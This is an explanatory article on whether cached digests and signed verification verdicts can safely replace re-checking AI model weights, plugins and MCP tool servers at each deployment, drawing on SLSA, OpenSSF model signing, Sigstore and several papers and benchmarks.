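# Can cached integrity checks replace re-verifying AI model weights, plugins and tool servers at deployment?

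## What an integrity check shows and what can be cached

An integrity check establishes whether a piece of software is the same one that a known party approved. Package managers run such checks on much of what they install, and the delay is unnoticeable for files of ordinary size. AI services are harder to check because the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) can fill more than a hundred gigabytes, and some smaller parts change after approval or run on machines that the operator does not control. Operators would like to check once and reuse the stored result. Whether that is sound depends on what the check showed and which part of the result they stored.

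Besides weights, an AI service usually has plugins and tool servers. A plugin is code or a set of instructions that someone installs into an AI agent, which is a model that acts through software. Instruction files called skills count as plugins too. A tool server is a program that offers functions, such as a database search, to a model. It usually does so over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. The server sends the application a list of its tools and the inputs each one expects, and the model picks from that list. Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can be a local process or a remote service.

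### An example service

Suppose a company serves a model with 140 GB of weights on 40 machines, called serving nodes. Each node keeps a copy of the weights on its own disk and restarts its model server five times a day. The model uses one plugin, which the plugin's author hosts in a Git repository, and two tool servers. The company runs one tool server on its own nodes, and another company runs the other remotely.

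*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) uses 140 GB, a realistic size, to represent a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. The paper is a single-author preprint with measurements from one rented virtual machine, so its ratios deserve more weight than its absolute times.

### The terms

An artifact is any file or bundle that the company deploys, such as a weight file, the plugin, or the container image that holds the local tool server.

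| Term | Meaning | Example in the service |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | A short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from the artifact's bytes | 64 characters that the SHA-256 function gives for one weight file; a change to a single bit gives a different 64 |
| Signature | Proof that the holder of a key or identity vouched for a digest | The model team signs the digests of all the weight files |
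| Attestation | A signed statement about an artifact | A scanning service signs the statement that it found no known malware in the plugin with this digest |
| Provenance | The record of where an artifact came from, often in the form of an attestation | The local tool server's image came from a named commit and a named build service |
| Policy | The rules that decide which artifacts may run | Weights need the model team's signature; plugins need a clean scan |
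| Trust root | The keys or identities that a verifier accepts without further proof | The model team's public key, which an administrator installed on all 40 nodes in advance |

To check a model's weights, the node computes the digest of every file, compares the results with the digests that the model team signed, and tests the signature against the trust root. A model is a directory of files, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all of them. It lists every file with its digest, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which cuts text into units for the model), and puts one signature over the whole list. The check would therefore fail even if an attacker swapped only the tokenizer and left the weights unchanged.

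An integrity check proves little without a policy for what counts as a pass. Until February 2025, GitHub's command-line verifier passed an artifact if it found any attestation for it, as GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) explains. An attestation can hold a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, instead of a record of the build. A user who wanted proof of where a program came from could therefore get a pass based only on the list of components. GitHub then changed the verifier to require build provenance by default. SLSA, a widely cited standard for software supply-chain security, is stricter. Its *Build* guidance recommends that the verifier confirm that the builder is on a list of trusted builders, check the signature, and compare the build's recorded inputs with the expected values.

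### What a pass establishes

If the weights pass the check, the company knows that the files on the node are bit-for-bit identical to files the model team vouched for. This rules out a corrupted download, tampering in storage, and an unknown party's model under a familiar name. It doesn't show that the model is safe. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* documentation warns that attestations are "not a guarantee that an artifact is secure", and that the software's consumer still has to set the criteria and weigh the risk.

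An integrity check leaves more doubt about weights than about ordinary code. A reviewer can read a plugin's code but cannot inspect 70 billion numbers that way, which is why Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights" and argues for signing them. With much conventional software, an independent team can also rebuild the program from source and compare digests, but training involves enough randomness that two runs of the same procedure produce different files. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) therefore conclude in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a digest authenticates the weights file but does not show how it was produced. If somebody poisoned the training run and the model team signed the result in good faith, the weights would still pass the check on every node.

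A valid signature from the model team doesn't show that the weights are current, because the team signed last year's weights as well. An attacker who controls the storage could put the old files back with their signature, and Kliukovkin points out that a check of the signer alone would accept them. A pin prevents this because it identifies one exact version by its digest or commit. For the plugin, a commit identifier always refers to one state of the code, whereas a Git branch name moves whenever the author adds a change, so a company that approves the branch name also approves whatever the author publishes there next. SLSA's *Terminology* page makes the same distinction for packages in general, describing a registry that resolves a changeable name into a fixed artifact.

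### Four moments for a check

The download is the earliest of the four. The program that fetches the weights handles every byte, so it can compute the digest as it downloads them. In Kliukovkin's test, this added less than 0.1% to the time for 140 GB. A pass at this point covers the file as it arrived, but not anything that happens on the disk afterwards.

The next chance to check integrity comes at admission, when the serving environment decides whether to accept a workload. On Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines, an admission controller reads the workload's description and can refuse it. The controller checks only a reference to the artifact, not the artifact itself. That is enough if the reference contains a container image's digest, because the container runtime then fetches the image by that digest. It isn't enough if the workload downloads its weights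 from a storage bucket after admission, since the bucket's contents can change in between. Kliukovkin examined KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes to which he contributes code, and found this weakness in two of its four delivery routes, including the ordinary download from object storage, which he regards as the prevailing practice.

A check can also run when the model server loads the weights from disk into memory, where it can detect changes to the file since the download. The check needs to come before the file is opened as a model, because opening some model files can run code. Cesarano and Monperrus recount how researchers in February 2024 found roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public hub for open models, with payloads that ran on any machine that loaded them. *Modelstamp* (2026) presents a tool that compares a file's size and then its SHA-256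 digest with a stored record before anything opens the file as a model.

An attacker can still change the file between the check and its use. This check-to-use gap, which security engineers call a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem, is longest when the file is checked on download, but a loader that verifies a file and then opens it again also leaves one. The system in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) avoids the gap by building the model from the same bytes in memory that it verified.

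Finally, a check can run while the service is running, though few designs do much of this. Kliukovkin's proposed design for KServe verifies the weights once, when the workload initializes, and he leaves continuous re-checking to future work. He also notes that if only the main container restarts, Kubernetes does not rerun the initialization step, so the model server reads the old files without a new check. In the example service, all five daily restarts could be of this kind.

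The operator can check a remote tool server only while it is running, because another company keeps the program on its own machines and the operator has no file to hash on download or loading. The operator does receive the server's list of tools. Cesarano and Monperrus count such tool descriptions among the artifacts on which an AI system depends. The operator can compute a digest of the list and compare it with the approved digest to see whether the description has changed. However, the code behind the description could change at any time without affecting the digest.

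### Two things to cache

The 40 nodes make 200 starts a day in total, so a full check at each start would mean reading 28 TB of weights a day. How long this takes depends on the hardware. On Kliukovkin's modest disk, hashing 140 GB in a separate pass added about 20 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates several minutes for 100 GB on an ordinary processor. In Kliukovkin's test, a new replica on a node that already held the weights was ready in 11.7 seconds, though his server loaded only a tiny model and a real one would need more time to fill the GPU's memory. Still, a check that takes a hundred times as long as the delivery step it protects will tempt operators to switch it off. Hashing during the download doesn't help with these starts, because a node that keeps its weights does not download them again.

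Verifying a signature adds overhead that does not grow with the size of the file. Many signers now use keyless signing, in which the signer proves an identity by logging in and a public log records the signature. According to Kliukovkin, verifying such a signature requires access to that public infrastructure, so clusters without an internet connection have to use ordinary keys. He did not measure the delay from these network calls. An outage may do more harm than the delay. He argues that a strict verifier must refuse to start the service on any error, because an attacker who controls storage could otherwise delete the signature. Under that rule, an hour-long outage of the log would keep the service from starting on any node that restarts during that hour.

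According to the documentation of the signing library *model-signing 1.1.1*, verification first checks the signature and then computes the digests of the model's files. Each step produces a result that can be stored.

A cached digest is a stored record that a given file has a given digest, so a machine can look up the digest without reading the file. When node 17 restarts, it looks up the digest of each weight file in its record instead of reading 140 GB of weights.

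A cached verdict is a stored record that a given digest passed a given policy. It lets a node skip fetching attestations, checking signatures, contacting outside services and applying the policy. The node still has to read the file to compute the digest it needs to look up the verdict, unless it also has a stored record of the file's digest.

The most useful record to cache depends on the component. Reading the weights takes most of the time needed to check them, so caching the digest helps most, while a cached verdict mainly protects against outages. The plugin is small enough to hash almost instantly at every start, but reviewing it takes longer, with a malware scan and perhaps an hour of a reviewer's time. For the remote tool server, the company can store a verdict on the tool list but has no program file to hash. MCP clients may also cache the tool list itself for a period specified in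 the server's response, a feature that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July. That cache saves network requests but doesn't record whether anyone approved the list.

One party can also make the judgement and let others reuse it. In an example from Google (2022), a package repository carries out the full verification at publication, when nobody is waiting, and then issues a verification summary attestation (VSA). A VSA is a signed cached verdict in a format that SLSA defines, and its fields include the artifact's digest and the policy. Whoever installs the package later checks the VSA and can ignore the evidence behind it. Because the VSA is signed, installers don't need to trust the repository's storage, but they do need to trust the verifier. According to SLSA, a VSA gives no protection if someone compromises the party that issued it.

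The cached digest and the verdict also go out of date for different reasons. If a faulty script overwrites a weight file on node 17, the cached digest for that file is immediately wrong, while the verdict remains correct for the old bytes, which the node no longer has. If a thief steals the model team's signing key and the company withdraws its trust in that key (a revocation), the files don't change and the cached digests on all 40 nodes remain accurate, but the verdict that let those weights run is no longer supported by a trusted signature.

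## What a cached verdict must record before it can be reused

When the thief stole the model team's key, none of the weights changed, yet the company could no longer rely on its earlier verdict. A verdict therefore depends on more than the digest. It is the output of a function with six inputs:

verdict = f(digest, evidence, policy, trust roots, verifier code, revocation state)

The evidence is the signatures and attestations the verifier read, such as the model team's signature and a scan report. The policy includes any parameters the operator filled in, such as the expected repository name. The verifier code is the specific version of the program that applied the policy. The revocation state is the list of withdrawn keys and signers the verifier had when it ran the check.

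If f always gives the same output for the same inputs, a stored verdict is as good as a fresh one while all six inputs stay the same. Once an input changes, the stored verdict may still be right, but the operator can't know without running f again or working out the effect of that change. A matching digest shows only that one of the six inputs is unchanged. A simple cache that maps digests to passes will keep returning a pass for weights that have sat unchanged on a disk for months, even if the policy or the keys have changed.

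Some checks can give different results for the same artifact. A malware scanner's database changes from day to day, and two reviewers can disagree about the same plugin. A guest post for SLSA (2025), which gives its author's opinion and not an official SLSA position, proposes a policy framework based on in-toto, a format for signed statements about the steps of a software supply chain. The framework requires verdicts to be reproducible, meaning that another verifier with the same artifact, policy and attestations reaches essentially the same result. A scan or review can fit this scheme if the scanner or reviewer signs the result and the verifier treats it as evidence. A different result from a later scan then counts as a change in the evidence.

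A cached verdict also needs an expiry time. In the guest post's demonstration, the verifier checks the policy's expiry date first and, if it has passed, returns a failure without running the other steps. Keys can expire too, so a pass can become a failure without any change to the files. The verifier can set the verdict's expiry time when it issues the pass, using the earliest end date among the policy, the keys and the evidence.

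### Inputs that change while the file stays the same

Trust roots can contain more than keys. In SLSA's *Verifying artifacts*, the verifier uses its own trust roots to look up an artifact's build level, SLSA's grade for the security of the build process. The sample configuration gives level 3 to one builder that runs on GitHub. If an administrator lowered that entry to 2, every artifact from that builder would fail a policy that requires level 3, even though the artifact, its provenance and the policy had not changed.

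The verifier's code can also be wrong. Docker's *CVE-2026-54787* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library that checks signatures from the software-signing project Sigstore. Operators who manage their own long-lived keys can give a key an end date, but the library did not check signature times against that date. An attacker with an expired key could therefore sign a file that the library might accept. A corrected version would reject that file, given the same signature, policy and keys. An operator who stored passes from the faulty version can identify them only if each record includes the library's version number.

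Verifiers often check revocation against a stored list. According to Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration*, which documents a product for verifying programs on protected hardware, a stored list is valid until its next-update time or a maximum age, 24 hours by default, whichever comes first. The list can be almost a day old when the verifier issues a pass, and a node that reuses the pass for another day may rely on information almost two days old. Operators can also turn off revocation checks temporarily if a problem with the list blocks verification. A pass issued during that time looks like any other unless its record includes the revocation state.

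### A full check worth storing

The more work a check takes, the more an operator saves by storing its result. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that artifacts such as models, datasets, packages and container images must pass before they enter training, fine-tuning or deployment. Each artifact comes with two sets of claims. Training claims cover how it was made, including the dataset versions, training code and software environment. Release claims cover how to use it safely, including its digest and file format, whether it contains custom code, the scan results with the scanner's version, and the permissions it needs, such as network or GPU access.

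The gate first checks the format and enforces rules for safe loading. It then verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans packages and model files for malicious content. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use signals from monitoring tools, such as an unexpected attempt to connect to the network. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and always writes a machine-readable record.

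In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model checkpoint and a tokenizer from a public hub. The files have no signing identity, and the format allows code to run on loading. The gate quarantines the download and records which claims are missing, what the scan found and what would fix the problem, such as repackaging the files in a permitted format. If the organization also loads the model in a sandbox and sees suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks the model.

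The proposal is a four-page position paper without measurements, so nobody yet knows how long the gate takes or how many bad artifacts it would catch. Two parts of its design are still useful for caching. Every claim refers to the artifact's digest, so an attacker cannot move a good file's claims to a bad file with the same name. The claims also include permissions, so the gate might allow an artifact only if it runs without network access. The cached record must include that limit, because a node could reuse the verdict only if it imposes the same one.

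### The fields of a verification summary

SLSA's VSA has fields for most of the inputs to f. SLSA (2025) released the current version of the specification, 1.2, in November 2025. The table lists the main fields and the values the example company might store for its 140 GB of weights. The digest in the first row is for the file list that the model team signed.

| Field | Status in version 1.2 | Value for the weights |
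|---|---|---|
| Subject | Required | Name "assistant-v7", digest 9c1f… |
| Verifier identity | Required | The company's verification service |
| Verifier version | Optional | 4.2 |
| Time verified | Optional | 5 October 2026, 06:00 UTC |
| Resource address | Required | Location of version 7 in the company's model store |
| Policy address | Required | Location of the policy for production weights |
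| Policy digest | Recommended | b7e0… |
| Input attestations | Optional | Digests of the model team's signature file (41aa…) and the scan report (d503…) |
| Result | Required | PASSED |
| Verified levels | Required | PRODUCTION_WEIGHTS, a label that the company chose |

In a SLSA verification summary attestation (VSA), the subject field records the artifact's digest, and the verifier's identity shows who made the judgement. SLSA requires anyone relying on a VSA to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. Otherwise, one service could use its key to sign verdicts in another's name. The verifier's code can change while its identity stays the same, so the verdict must also record the verifier's version.

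A policy address alone is weak evidence of which rules applied, because an administrator can edit the file at that address. The policy file's digest identifies the exact text, and SLSA has recommended including it since version 1.1.

A VSA does not have to list the input attestations the verifier used, but if it lists any, it must list them all, each with its digest. The list may be optional because SLSA names confidentiality as one use of VSAs, which let a producer show that a check took place without revealing how it builds its software.

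There is no field for trust roots or revocation state. The company could add the accepted keys and the revocation list to its policy file, so that one digest covers everything, but that digest would then change with every update of the revocation list, perhaps daily. It could instead store separate digests for the keys and the revocation list. The sample VSA in the guest post for SLSA does something similar by listing a file of policy parameters among the input attestations, although the file isn't an attestation.

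### The checking procedure and the missing expiry date

SLSA sets out seven steps that every consumer of a VSA must carry out:

1. Check the VSA's signature against the consumer's trust roots.
2. Compare the subject's digest with the artifact's digest.
3. Check that the statement is of the VSA type.
4. Check that the verifier's identity matches the key that signed.
5. Compare the resource address with the expected one.
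6. Check that the result is PASSED.
7. Check that the verified levels contain the expected value.

None of these steps compares the policy digest, the time or the input attestations. The specification lets consumers check further fields but does not require it. A node could follow the procedure exactly and still accept a two-year-old pass issued under a policy the company has since replaced.

The procedure makes sense for a VSA's main purpose, delegation. SLSA gives the example of a consumer who leaves the whole decision to a verifier, and compares this with traditional code signing. Someone who trusts a package repository in this way doesn't need to know its rules. But an operator that caches its own verdicts wrote the rules and needs to know whether they have changed since the check, so the optional comparisons become necessary.

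Version 1.2 of SLSA's VSA format has no expiry field, and neither does the working draft of the next version. The consumer can set a maximum age instead. In the guest post, for example, the checking program rejects any VSA older than a configured limit, such as 24 hours. This requires the time of verification, which SLSA made optional in version 1.1, so a consumer with an age limit should reject any VSA that lacks it.

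The verifier could add its own expiry date, because SLSA permits extra fields. But consumers must ignore fields they don't recognize, so a standard consumer would accept the VSA after it expires. SLSA's guidelines for provenance, its format for build records, advise against adding fields that would turn a refusal into an approval if ignored. An added expiry date is safe only if the company controls every consumer, as it does on its 40 nodes.

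### Macaron's summaries as a cache

Oracle's Macaron, a tool that checks software components against a policy, produces verification summary attestations (VSAs). Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* lists caching as one of their uses, because a full Macaron run can be resource-intensive or inconvenient.

Macaron's VSA contains the time, the tool's version and the full text of the policy, whereas SLSA requires the policy's address and recommends a digest. The full text lets an operator see later which rules applied. But the sample policy requires three checks by name and includes another file. The VSA contains neither the code of those checks nor the included file, so the same policy text could mean something else in another version of Macaron. A consumer therefore has to compare both the text and the version.

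Macaron's documented VSA format has no list of input attestations, so a consumer can't tell from the VSA whether the evidence has changed. Macaron also currently leaves the verified levels empty. A consumer that follows SLSA's seventh step therefore finds no value to match and, on a strict reading, must reject the VSA. Macaron's summaries can work as a cache for a consumer written for them, but not for every program that accepts VSAs. Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* describes a format closer to what a cache needs, since it includes a digest of the policy's content and a list of the input attestations.

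### Hard cases

A file's name and modification time are not inputs to f and don't determine the digest, so neither is a reliable key for a cached verdict, although using them avoids reading the file. Someone can put different content under the same name. A program that can write to a file can usually set its modification time too, and copying tools often preserve the old time. A new modification time is a good reason to recompute the digest, but an unchanged one doesn't prove that the bytes are the same.

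A name is still useful alongside the digest. In the guest post, verification fails if the name matches but the digest differs, or if the digest matches but the name differs. The second rule prevents an attacker from presenting an approved old release under the name of a new one.

A pass under a looser policy still has the right digest and may have a valid signature. For example, a pass from GitHub's verifier before February 2025 might not hold under the stricter default that followed. Because that default came with the tool, even a company that never edited its own policy would need to know the tool's version to find the affected records.

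A pass under a stricter policy can sometimes count for a looser one. SLSA's levels are cumulative within a track (a group of related requirements), so a consumer who needs build level 2 can accept a VSA for build level 3. Most company policies can't be ranked this way. If one requires a scan and another requires two signatures, passing one doesn't show that an artifact would pass the other.

The company might also run an internal test service where researchers may load unsigned models from a public hub. A pass for that service should not let the same weights run in production. SLSA's fifth step compares resource addresses to keep a VSA to its intended purpose. But SLSA recommends using the address from which the consumer fetches the artifact, so the step doesn't separate two services that fetch from the same storage location. The company then has to compare the policy digest as well, use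 a different label for each service in the verified levels, or define resource addresses by service. SLSA allows the last option if the producer tells consumers what values to expect.

If the checked workload can write to the record store, the record proves little. For example, if a plugin's account can edit the file of stored verdicts, a malicious update to the plugin could add its own digest marked PASSED. Signing the verdicts prevents this forgery if the workload can't use the signing key, but the workload could still replace a recent failure with an older, validly signed pass. To prevent that, only the verifier should be able to write to the store, and nodes should have read-only access.

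The cached digest needs the same protection. If an intruder on node 17 can replace a weight file and leave the old digest in the node's records, the node will look up the old digest and find a genuine signed pass for it.

Wrongly reusing a cached failure blocks a good artifact, which is safer than running a bad one but can cause an outage. How long a failure should last depends on why the check failed. If a scan found malicious code in a plugin, the failure holds until an input changes, for example because the scanner's maker corrects a false alarm. If the verifier couldn't reach a signing log, the check never finished, so there is no verdict to store. A node that stored this error as a failure for 24 hours could turn an hour-long outage into a day-long one.

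When evidence is missing, Tan and colleagues quarantine the artifact rather than pass or fail it. The VSA format allows only PASSED or FAILED as a result, so a company that wants to store a quarantine has to record it as FAILED and keep the details elsewhere. Those details should include which evidence is missing, so that the verifier can re-evaluate the artifact when, say, a signature arrives.

### Changing one input at a time

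To cover every input, the company adds three items to the VSA for its weights: the digest of the trust root file, the digest of the revocation list, and the earliest end date among the policy, the keys and the evidence. It also writes its own checking program for the nodes, because a standard consumer would ignore these items. The table shows how changing one thing at a time affects the stored pass.

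| Change | Does the stored pass still hold? |
|---|---|
| A faulty script overwrites one weight file | No. The pass is still correct for the old bytes, but the node now has different ones. |
| A new scan report finds malicious code in a file beside the weights | No. The evidence has changed, and a new evaluation would probably fail. |
| The policy gains a rule that weights need two signatures | No. The weights fail until a second team signs them. |
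| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in a policy comment | The verdict would be the same, but the policy digest no longer matches. |
| An administrator adds another team's key to the trust roots | The verdict would normally be the same, but the digest of the trust root file no longer matches. |
| The verifier moves from version 4.2 to 4.3 | Unknown until the company evaluates again or studies the changes in the code. |
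| The revocation list gains the model team's key | No. The signature no longer counts, and the team has to sign again with a new key. |
| The revocation list gains a key that nobody used for these weights | The verdict would be the same, but the digest of the list no longer matches. |
| The policy's end date passes | No, although no file has changed. |
| Node 17 restarts, or node 18 uses the same VSA | Yes. Neither the restart nor the choice of node is an input to f. |

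In three of these rows, a strict comparison would reject the record even though the verdict would stay the same. The company could write rules that recognize harmless changes, but each rule is another place for a mistake. Evaluating again is usually better because it takes little work. Only the overwritten file forces a node to read weights from disk. In the other cases, the verifier fetches the evidence and applies the policy using the cached digest. One verifier can do this once for all 40 nodes and issue a new VSA, and each node then checks one signature and compares a few short fields. The nodes still need a way to learn that an input has changed, because a VSA that was correct at 06:00 doesn't reflect a key the company revoked at noon.

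## Checking model weights before loading them

Node 17 has to read all 140 GB of weights at least once before it can use a cached digest or a stored verdict. That first full check goes as follows:

1. List every file that shapes the model's behaviour.
2. Compute the digest of each file.
3. Compare the file names and digests with the manifest, which is the list that the model team signed.
4. Check that the manifest's signature is valid and that the policy accepts the signer.
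5. Deserialize the model, which means rebuilding it in memory from the files.

Steps 2 to 4 can run in any order as long as all of them finish before step 5. Checking the signature first, as the library in *model-signing 1.1.1* does, saves time when the signature is bad, because the check ends before the node reads any weights.

### Which files to list

The weights make up nearly all the bytes, but other files also affect the answers. These include the tokenizer, the configuration, which describes the model's structure, and the prompt template, which arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages into the text that the model reads. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a base model for some task. Some model folders also contain Python code that the loader runs. If the company signed only the weights, somebody could rewrite the prompt template and every digest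 would still match.

The check must fail if a listed file is missing from the folder or if the folder contains an unlisted file, because a loader that picks files by name might open an extra one that nobody signed. In its *signature verification* instructions for the Granite models, IBM tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified files in their local copy, but the command skips two items that belong to the version-control system Git. Skipped items are not checked, so the skip list belongs in the company's policy, where changing it would also change the policy digest.

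### The signed manifest

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), developed by a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) with industry partners, gives signers a common format for the manifest. The format contains the file list, a signature over it, and an optional section for custom annotations. No software supported that section when Maruseac and colleagues announced the format in June 2025, but they hoped to add details there such as the training data sources and the hardware used.

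The signature file is stored beside the model, so signing doesn't change the files it covers. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the signature file's nested structure. The file list is an in-toto statement. An envelope holds the statement and its signature together, so they don't need separate files. An outer bundle adds whatever the verifier needs to check the signature.

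OMS lets users choose their trust root, so signers can use a plain key pair, a self-signed certificate, a company's own certificate system, or keyless signing through a public or private Sigstore service. For keyless signing, the training workflow proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. It then uploads the certificate with the model, along with proof that the public log contains the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this lets users verify the model after the certificate has expired. The company can also use the log to notice an insider who signs a model in its name.

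With keyless signing, a valid signature alone proves almost nothing, because anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account can make one. The verifier has to specify the identity it expects and the provider that must confirm it. IBM's command, for example, accepts only a particular IBM email address. The example company would do better to name its automated training workflow than an employee, who may change jobs or sign an experiment by mistake.

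OpenSSF recommends checking the signature each time a model is used, including when someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it to make another model. In an OpenSSF article on the use of OMS at NVIDIA's and Google's model hubs, Maruseac advises readers to "verify it every time you use it". If each restart counts as a use, the example service needs 200 checks a day.

### Why the file must stay closed until the check ends

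Some model formats store more than numbers. Many machine-learning tools rely on Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions on the machine, so loading a pickle file can run any code its author put there.

Suppose an intruder replaces a pickle file, and the model server loads the file before checking it. Loading it runs the intruder's code with all of the server's permissions. That code could restore the original file so that the check passes. Even if the check failed, the code would already have run.

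The library in *Modelstamp* enforces the safe order. Its load function first authenticates the manifest if the user has supplied a key, then compares the file's size and digest with the manifest. Next, it checks the software environment against the one in which the model was saved, and only then deserializes the model. The size comparison takes almost no time and catches a truncated file before hashing starts.

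The library compares environments because a package upgrade can change how a model behaves without changing the model's files. By default, a difference in the environment produces only a warning, whereas a wrong digest stops the load. The library tracks packages such as scikit-learn, which people mostly use for smaller models on tables of data, but not PyTorch or Transformers, so the example company would have to write its own list of relevant packages.

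The evaluation also tried eight ways of tampering with a model or its manifest. The library rejected four of them and accepted four, all as its design predicted:

| Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Changed the model but left the manifest alone | Replaced both the model and an unsigned manifest |
| Changed the digest in an unsigned manifest | Changed the model's description in an unsigned manifest |
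| Replaced a signed pair with an unsigned pair when the verifier required a key | Replaced the pair and signed it with the real shared key |
| Replaced the pair and signed it with an untrusted key | Put back an older pair with a valid signature |

These eight cases test whether the library works as described, not how many real attacks it would stop. Modelstamp's shared key would be a serious weakness for the example company. The same secret both signs and checks models, so all 40 nodes would need it, and an intruder on any node could sign a bad model that the other 39 would accept. With an OMS signature made by a private key, the nodes hold only the public key, which cannot sign anything.

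Verifying a pickle file's signature before loading it doesn't help if the file already contained malicious code when the model team signed it. The company can avoid this by accepting only formats such as safetensors, which store the weights and a short description of their layout but no executable code.

### How long hashing takes

In the benchmark for *Modelstamp*, SHA-256 ran at 307 to 312 MiB/s (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes), and a file of 1 GiB, or 1,024 MiB, took 3.334 s. At 310 MiB/s, the example weights would take about 7 minutes:

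140,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,048,576 = 133,514 MiB

133,514 MiB ÷ 310 MiB/s ≈ 431 s

The benchmark used synthetic files of at most 1 GiB, so the estimate extrapolates its result by a factor of 130. Each time is the median of three runs on a processor the paper does not name. An extra run beforehand loaded the file into memory, so the times exclude most of the wait for the disk. The paper warns against applying the speed outside the benchmark environment.

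Sigstore published timings for an early version of the model-signing software, from a single run on each of two machines. The largest model tested was Falcon-7B, at 14 GB. The table scales each result to 140 GB and multiplies it by the five restarts a day on each node.

| Test | Machine | Measured | 140 GB at the same rate | Five restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Modelstamp* | Processor not named | 1 GiB in 3.334 s | 7 min | 36 min |
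| Sigstore, without parallel hashing | 48 virtual processors, 200 GB of memory | 14 GB in 11.8 s | 2 min | 10 min |
| Sigstore, 1 GB pieces in parallel | 48 virtual processors, 200 GB of memory | 14 GB in 1.8 s | 18 s | 90 s |
| Sigstore, 1 GB pieces in parallel | 2 virtual processors, 4 GB of memory | 14 GB in 2 min 3 s | 20 min | 1 h 43 min |

The 18 s estimate could be too high or too low. Verifying an 8 KB model took 0.6 s on the same machine, so about a third of the 1.8 s was fixed overhead that wouldn't grow with the model. Counting that overhead only once lowers the estimate to about 13 s. But checking 14 GB in 1.8 s means reading nearly 8 GB/s. The benchmark had to sign each model before verifying it, and the machine had memory to spare, so the files were probably still in memory. A node that has just rebooted has to read from disk, which takes 70 s for 140 GB at 2 GB/s, regardless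 of how many processors it has.

Parallel hashing made no difference on the small machine, where the other method took 2 min 2 s. The small machine's result for 140 GB is close to the 20 minutes Kliukovkin measured for a separate hashing pass on a modest disk.

The value of a cached digest therefore depends on the hardware. If the company's nodes resemble the 48-processor machine, the cache saves each node a minute or two a day, which hardly justifies the risk of a stale record. On nodes like the small machine, it saves more than an hour and a half. The company can find out how long its own nodes take by timing one full check after a reboot.

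### Merkle trees

A normal SHA-256 computation can't use many processors on one long file, because it works through the file in small blocks and each step needs the result of the step before. The parallel test above avoided this by cutting large files into 1 GB pieces and hashing them separately.

A Merkle tree also hashes pieces separately, but it then combines their digests in pairs until one remains. Take a file of four chunks, c1 to c4, and a hash function H:

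1. Hash each chunk: h1 = H(c1), h2 = H(c2), h3 = H(c3), h4 = H(c4). Four processors can do this at the same time.
2. Join neighbouring digests and hash each pair: h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4).
3. Join the two results and hash them: root = H(h12, h34).

The model team signs the root, which depends on every byte of the file. If somebody changes c3, only h3, h34 and the root change. A machine that kept the old digests can then compute the new root with three hashes instead of seven. It can also find the change by comparing the old and new trees from the top. The roots differ, h12 matches, h34 differs, and below h34 only h3 differs.

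The saving grows with file size. Splitting a 140 GB file into chunks of 8,192 bytes gives about 17 million of them, with 25 levels of paired hashes above them in the tree. After one chunk changes, the machine has to compute 26 hashes, compared with about 34 million for the whole tree.

A file's Merkle root differs from its ordinary SHA-256 digest, even if every step uses SHA-256. A node can't check the root against a manifest that lists only ordinary file digests, so the model team would have to sign the root as well. The signer and the verifier also have to agree on the chunk size and on what to do when a level has an odd number of digests, or identical weights can give different roots.

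### Hashing on a GPU

GPUs run thousands of small computations at once, which suits hashing the bottom level of a Merkle tree. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a library that hashes a model after its weights are in GPU memory. Each GPU thread hashes one 8,192-byte chunk, and further threads combine the digests in pairs.

Getting the chunks to the threads is hard because PyTorch may scatter a model's layers across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three designs. One copies all the layers into a single region, which needs as much spare memory as the model. Another builds a tree for each layer. The third, the in-place design, leaves the layers where they are and uses a table to direct each thread to its chunk. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the 8.6 GB GPT2-XL, and it was the fastest design in most tests.

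On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, the in-place design was 11 to 269 times as fast as a Sigstore baseline on a 64-core AMD processor. The highest figure was for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. The GPU's advantage was smaller with SHA-256, from 1.1 to 30 times across all designs and models, because modern processors have instructions that speed up that hash function. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the in-place design reached 52 times the processor's speed with SHA-256 on GPT2-XL.

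These ratios don't translate directly into a time for the example service. The largest model tested was one-sixteenth the size of the example weights, and the ratios compare only hashing time, not the time to read from disk. The baseline was also an ordinary sequential hash, but in Sigstore's test, splitting the work across 48 virtual processors made verification more than six times as fast without a GPU.

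The greater benefit may be that the node avoids reading 140 GB a second time for the check. The model server has to copy the weights into the GPU's memory at every start anyway, and if the GPU hashes them there, the company may not need a cached digest for the weights at all. This works only with a file format that runs no code, because the server loads the weights before the GPU checks them. The node has to hash the configuration, tokenizer and prompt template separately, because they don't go through this step. Sentry currently supports only NVIDIA GPUs.

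Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, make larger claims for a similar design, which they also connect to planned security features in Intel hardware. They write that GPU hashing cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds and takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The paper contains no measurements to support either figure, and its "Performance Results" section is empty.

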